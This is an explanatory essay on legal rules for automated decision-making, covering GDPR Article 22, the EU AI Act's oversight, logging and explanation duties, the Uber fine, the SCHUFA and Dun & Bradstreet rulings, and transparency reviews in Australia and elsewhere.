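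A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every score. Guidelines from 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, not token. A 2025 draft from the Dutch data protection authority adds that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it.

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, she could not get an explanation from either, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not decided anything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on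 it.

In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling applies less clearly when staff often ignore the score. In the European Commission's experiment, biased grades influenced the choices of recruiters and lenders, who were probably not drawing strongly on them. Article 22 may therefore not cover a model that makes an organisation's decisions less fair overall without determining any one of them.

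Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations there may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. An employer can provide the safeguards only if it knows that it is automating decisions. In a 2026 review of recruitment, the UK's data protection regulator found that some employers did not know. An employer can easily make this mistake if software rejects everyone below a certain score and staff read only the remaining applications. It may think that people make its hiring decisions, although no person considered the applicants the software rejected.

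The AI Act, by contrast, requires the developer, which it calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, but it does not generally require a person to decide each case. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

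Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements cover much of what researchers think a reviewer needs. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not properly address how design and context cause automation bias. A developer can put a warning about the bias on the screen, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

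### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaching Article 22. The authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Reuters (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) dated the decision to 17 August and described the fine as the second largest yet under the GDPR.

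The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October) summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings continued. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains that the suspensions and closures counted as automated decisions because no person took part in them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

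Uber disputes part of this account. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, which would undermine an important part of the case if the appeal court agrees. It also says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which affects how much harm they did but not whether a person was involved. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

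The authority says that Uber has stopped the practice. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, but the fine came six years later, and Uber has appealed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum. The fine does not compensate the drivers, who would need a separate claim, which a Swiss digital rights group is preparing.

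The rule behind the fine may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new text would make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states are still negotiating, so the current Article 22 remains in force.

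### Telling people that software is involved

Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about decisions covered by Article 22. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers before they use a high-risk system at work, and deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Under this rule alone, a bank would have to tell a customer that she is chatting with software, but not that another model scored her loan application.

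Australia has evidence of how well such duties work. In October 2025 its information commissioner searched the public information of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Freedom of information law already required them to publish information about how they make decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports the results:

| What the agency had published | Agencies |
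|---|---|
| A statement that it used automated decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automated decisions, without confirming their use | 9 |
| Nothing about automated decisions | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions. Some of the 19 agencies may have had the power to automate decisions without using it, so the table does not show that all 19 were hiding something. But the public could not tell which agencies had not used the power.

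One regulator said that it did not use AI without human oversight, but the commissioner found evidence that its website calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true if the calculator was not AI. Similarly, an agency could have left Robodebt's averaging formula out of a statement limited to AI, because the formula was not AI. The commissioner therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning, and to list the decisions involved.

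From 10 December 2026, Australia's privacy law requires organisations to say in their privacy policies whether computer programs make, or substantially and directly contribute to, decisions that significantly affect people. Because the duty covers computer programs in general, it should apply to systems like Robodebt. But a privacy policy describes types of decision, so a job seeker would not learn from it that the software had stopped her benefit without applying a discretion in the law.

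### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Companies and their customers have disagreed about what this means, especially when a company considers its formula a trade secret.

The Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is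 close to a counterfactual explanation and shares its weakness, because the company may choose which changes to mention.

A company can still claim that the information is a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The ruling has had some effect. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. In November, according to PPC Land, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores.

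If the bank's software automatically refused the applicant who scored 0.81, under the ruling she could ask how her income and card payments had affected the score, which would be more useful to her than a general notice. If a loan officer had genuinely considered her case, Article 22 would probably not apply, and her right to this explanation would be much less certain.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank might meet its obligation by telling her that the model's score counted heavily and that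 her credit history was too short, but she might still not know what would have got her the loan.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions (BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026)). An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc is less optimistic about Article 86, since it applies only to high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The two views are compatible, because the article could help an applicant whose case a loan officer reviewed but add little for someone refused automatically by software.

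### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

An explanation is hard to check unless somebody recorded what the system did. Article 12 of the AI Act will require developers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 13 will require developers to give deployers instructions covering what the system is for, how accurate it is, what could go wrong and how to interpret its output. A hospital or council that buys a system could then compare its own results with these instructions.

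Deployers will have to follow these instructions, monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Article 26 also requires them to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Six months is short for many decisions. A recruiter that uses a model to predict who will stay for two years, and keeps the logs for only six months, will delete them long before it can find out whether the predictions were right. It would have to recognise that its purpose calls for a longer period. Banks keep their logs under the record-keeping rules in financial law.

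Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, following a written plan. The 2026 amendment removed the duty to use a European Commission template for this plan, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Developers can now fit plans to their systems more easily, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare. With or without the template, developers largely choose what to measure, so the plan for a hospital model could still omit data on how ill patients are.

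Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory lending model might qualify. Developers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days in the most urgent cases, such as serious disruption to critical infrastructure. These limits don't shorten the detection delay. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident and reports it 15 days later, it has met the usual deadline, but the authority learns of the incident 75 days after it happened.

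### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

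One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

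Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this. The law firm White & Case also concludes, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies have to do. The delay itself harms refused applicants, who must wait longer for the Act's protections. Companies can't count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

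Some systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a lending model in November 2027 could avoid the duties that apply to the same model launched a month later. It may be hard to tell whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant design change. Systems for public authorities must comply even if nobody changes them, by August 2030 at the latest according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

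It is less clear whether Articles 72, 73 and 86 apply yet. The postponement covers Articles 12 to 14 and 26, which are in Chapter III of the Act, but not these three, which are in Chapter IX and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, all three depend on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that define this term have also been postponed. If a person relied on Article 86 before December 2027, the deployer would probably argue that no system was legally high-risk yet.

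| Main duty | Where | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions, and information about them | EU, GDPR | May 2018 |
| Safeguards for significant automated decisions | UK | 5 February 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | EU, AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Describing automated decisions in privacy policies | Australia | 10 December 2026 |
| Rules on automated decision-making technology | California | 1 January 2027 |
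| Logs, instructions and human oversight for lending, recruitment and benefits | EU, AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Annual audits | Illinois | 2028 |
| The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | EU, AI Act | 2 August 2028 |

### Audits and courts

Few of these laws require independent audits. Under the AI Act, the developers of most lending and recruitment systems will assess their own products before they sell them. Authorities can investigate later, but they need a reason to choose one system over thousands of others. Illinois's annual audits could make checks more regular, but nobody will know the results, or whether anyone acts on them, before 2028.

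People can also challenge automated decisions in court without a law specific to automation. In January 2025 a High Court judge in Pretoria ruled against the South African government over its Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment to people with almost no income. Applicants had to apply online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. If too much money had come into an account, the system could refuse the grant, even if the money was a loan or a gift from a relative. As with Robodebt, the data did not measure people's actual income, and campaigners could show this without examining a complicated model.

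The government appealed. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the court's order, so the applicants' victory did not immediately change how the government checked their claims.

### Does transparency make anyone accountable?

The Uber case is good evidence that it can. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group now preparing the claim for compensation, had helped French drivers seek data about the decisions that affected their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. A single driver with a blocked account might have blamed bad luck or a technical fault, but with more than 170 drivers, a human rights group could show the regulator a pattern.

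Sceptics can point out that those drivers needed a lot of help. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Even people who know their rights may lack the time or skill to use them. As Kroll argued, an explanation of one refusal also reveals little about how a system treats a whole group. The Australian review shows a more basic problem, that agencies can neglect a duty to publish for years if they face no consequences.

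Violations do not reliably lead to penalties either. Between 2018 and 2023, Dutch regulators imposed a fine in only 0.03% of data protection cases. An analysis from May 2026 found that European regulators had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, and that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of that amount. These figures cover all data protection cases, and a challenge may fail. But a company's managers could reasonably conclude that a fine is unlikely, and that they may be able to delay or overturn one if it comes.

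The sceptics are right that publishing information changes little by itself, so disclosure should be combined with enforcement. Disclosure is still necessary, because the drivers and the regulator could not have challenged decisions they knew nothing about. A regulator could start cheaply by asking each organisation for a list of the decisions its software makes, then applying for a loan, a job or a benefit itself to see whether the list is complete. This would also identify employers who don't realise they are automating decisions, and who therefore cannot comply with a duty to disclose until somebody tells them.
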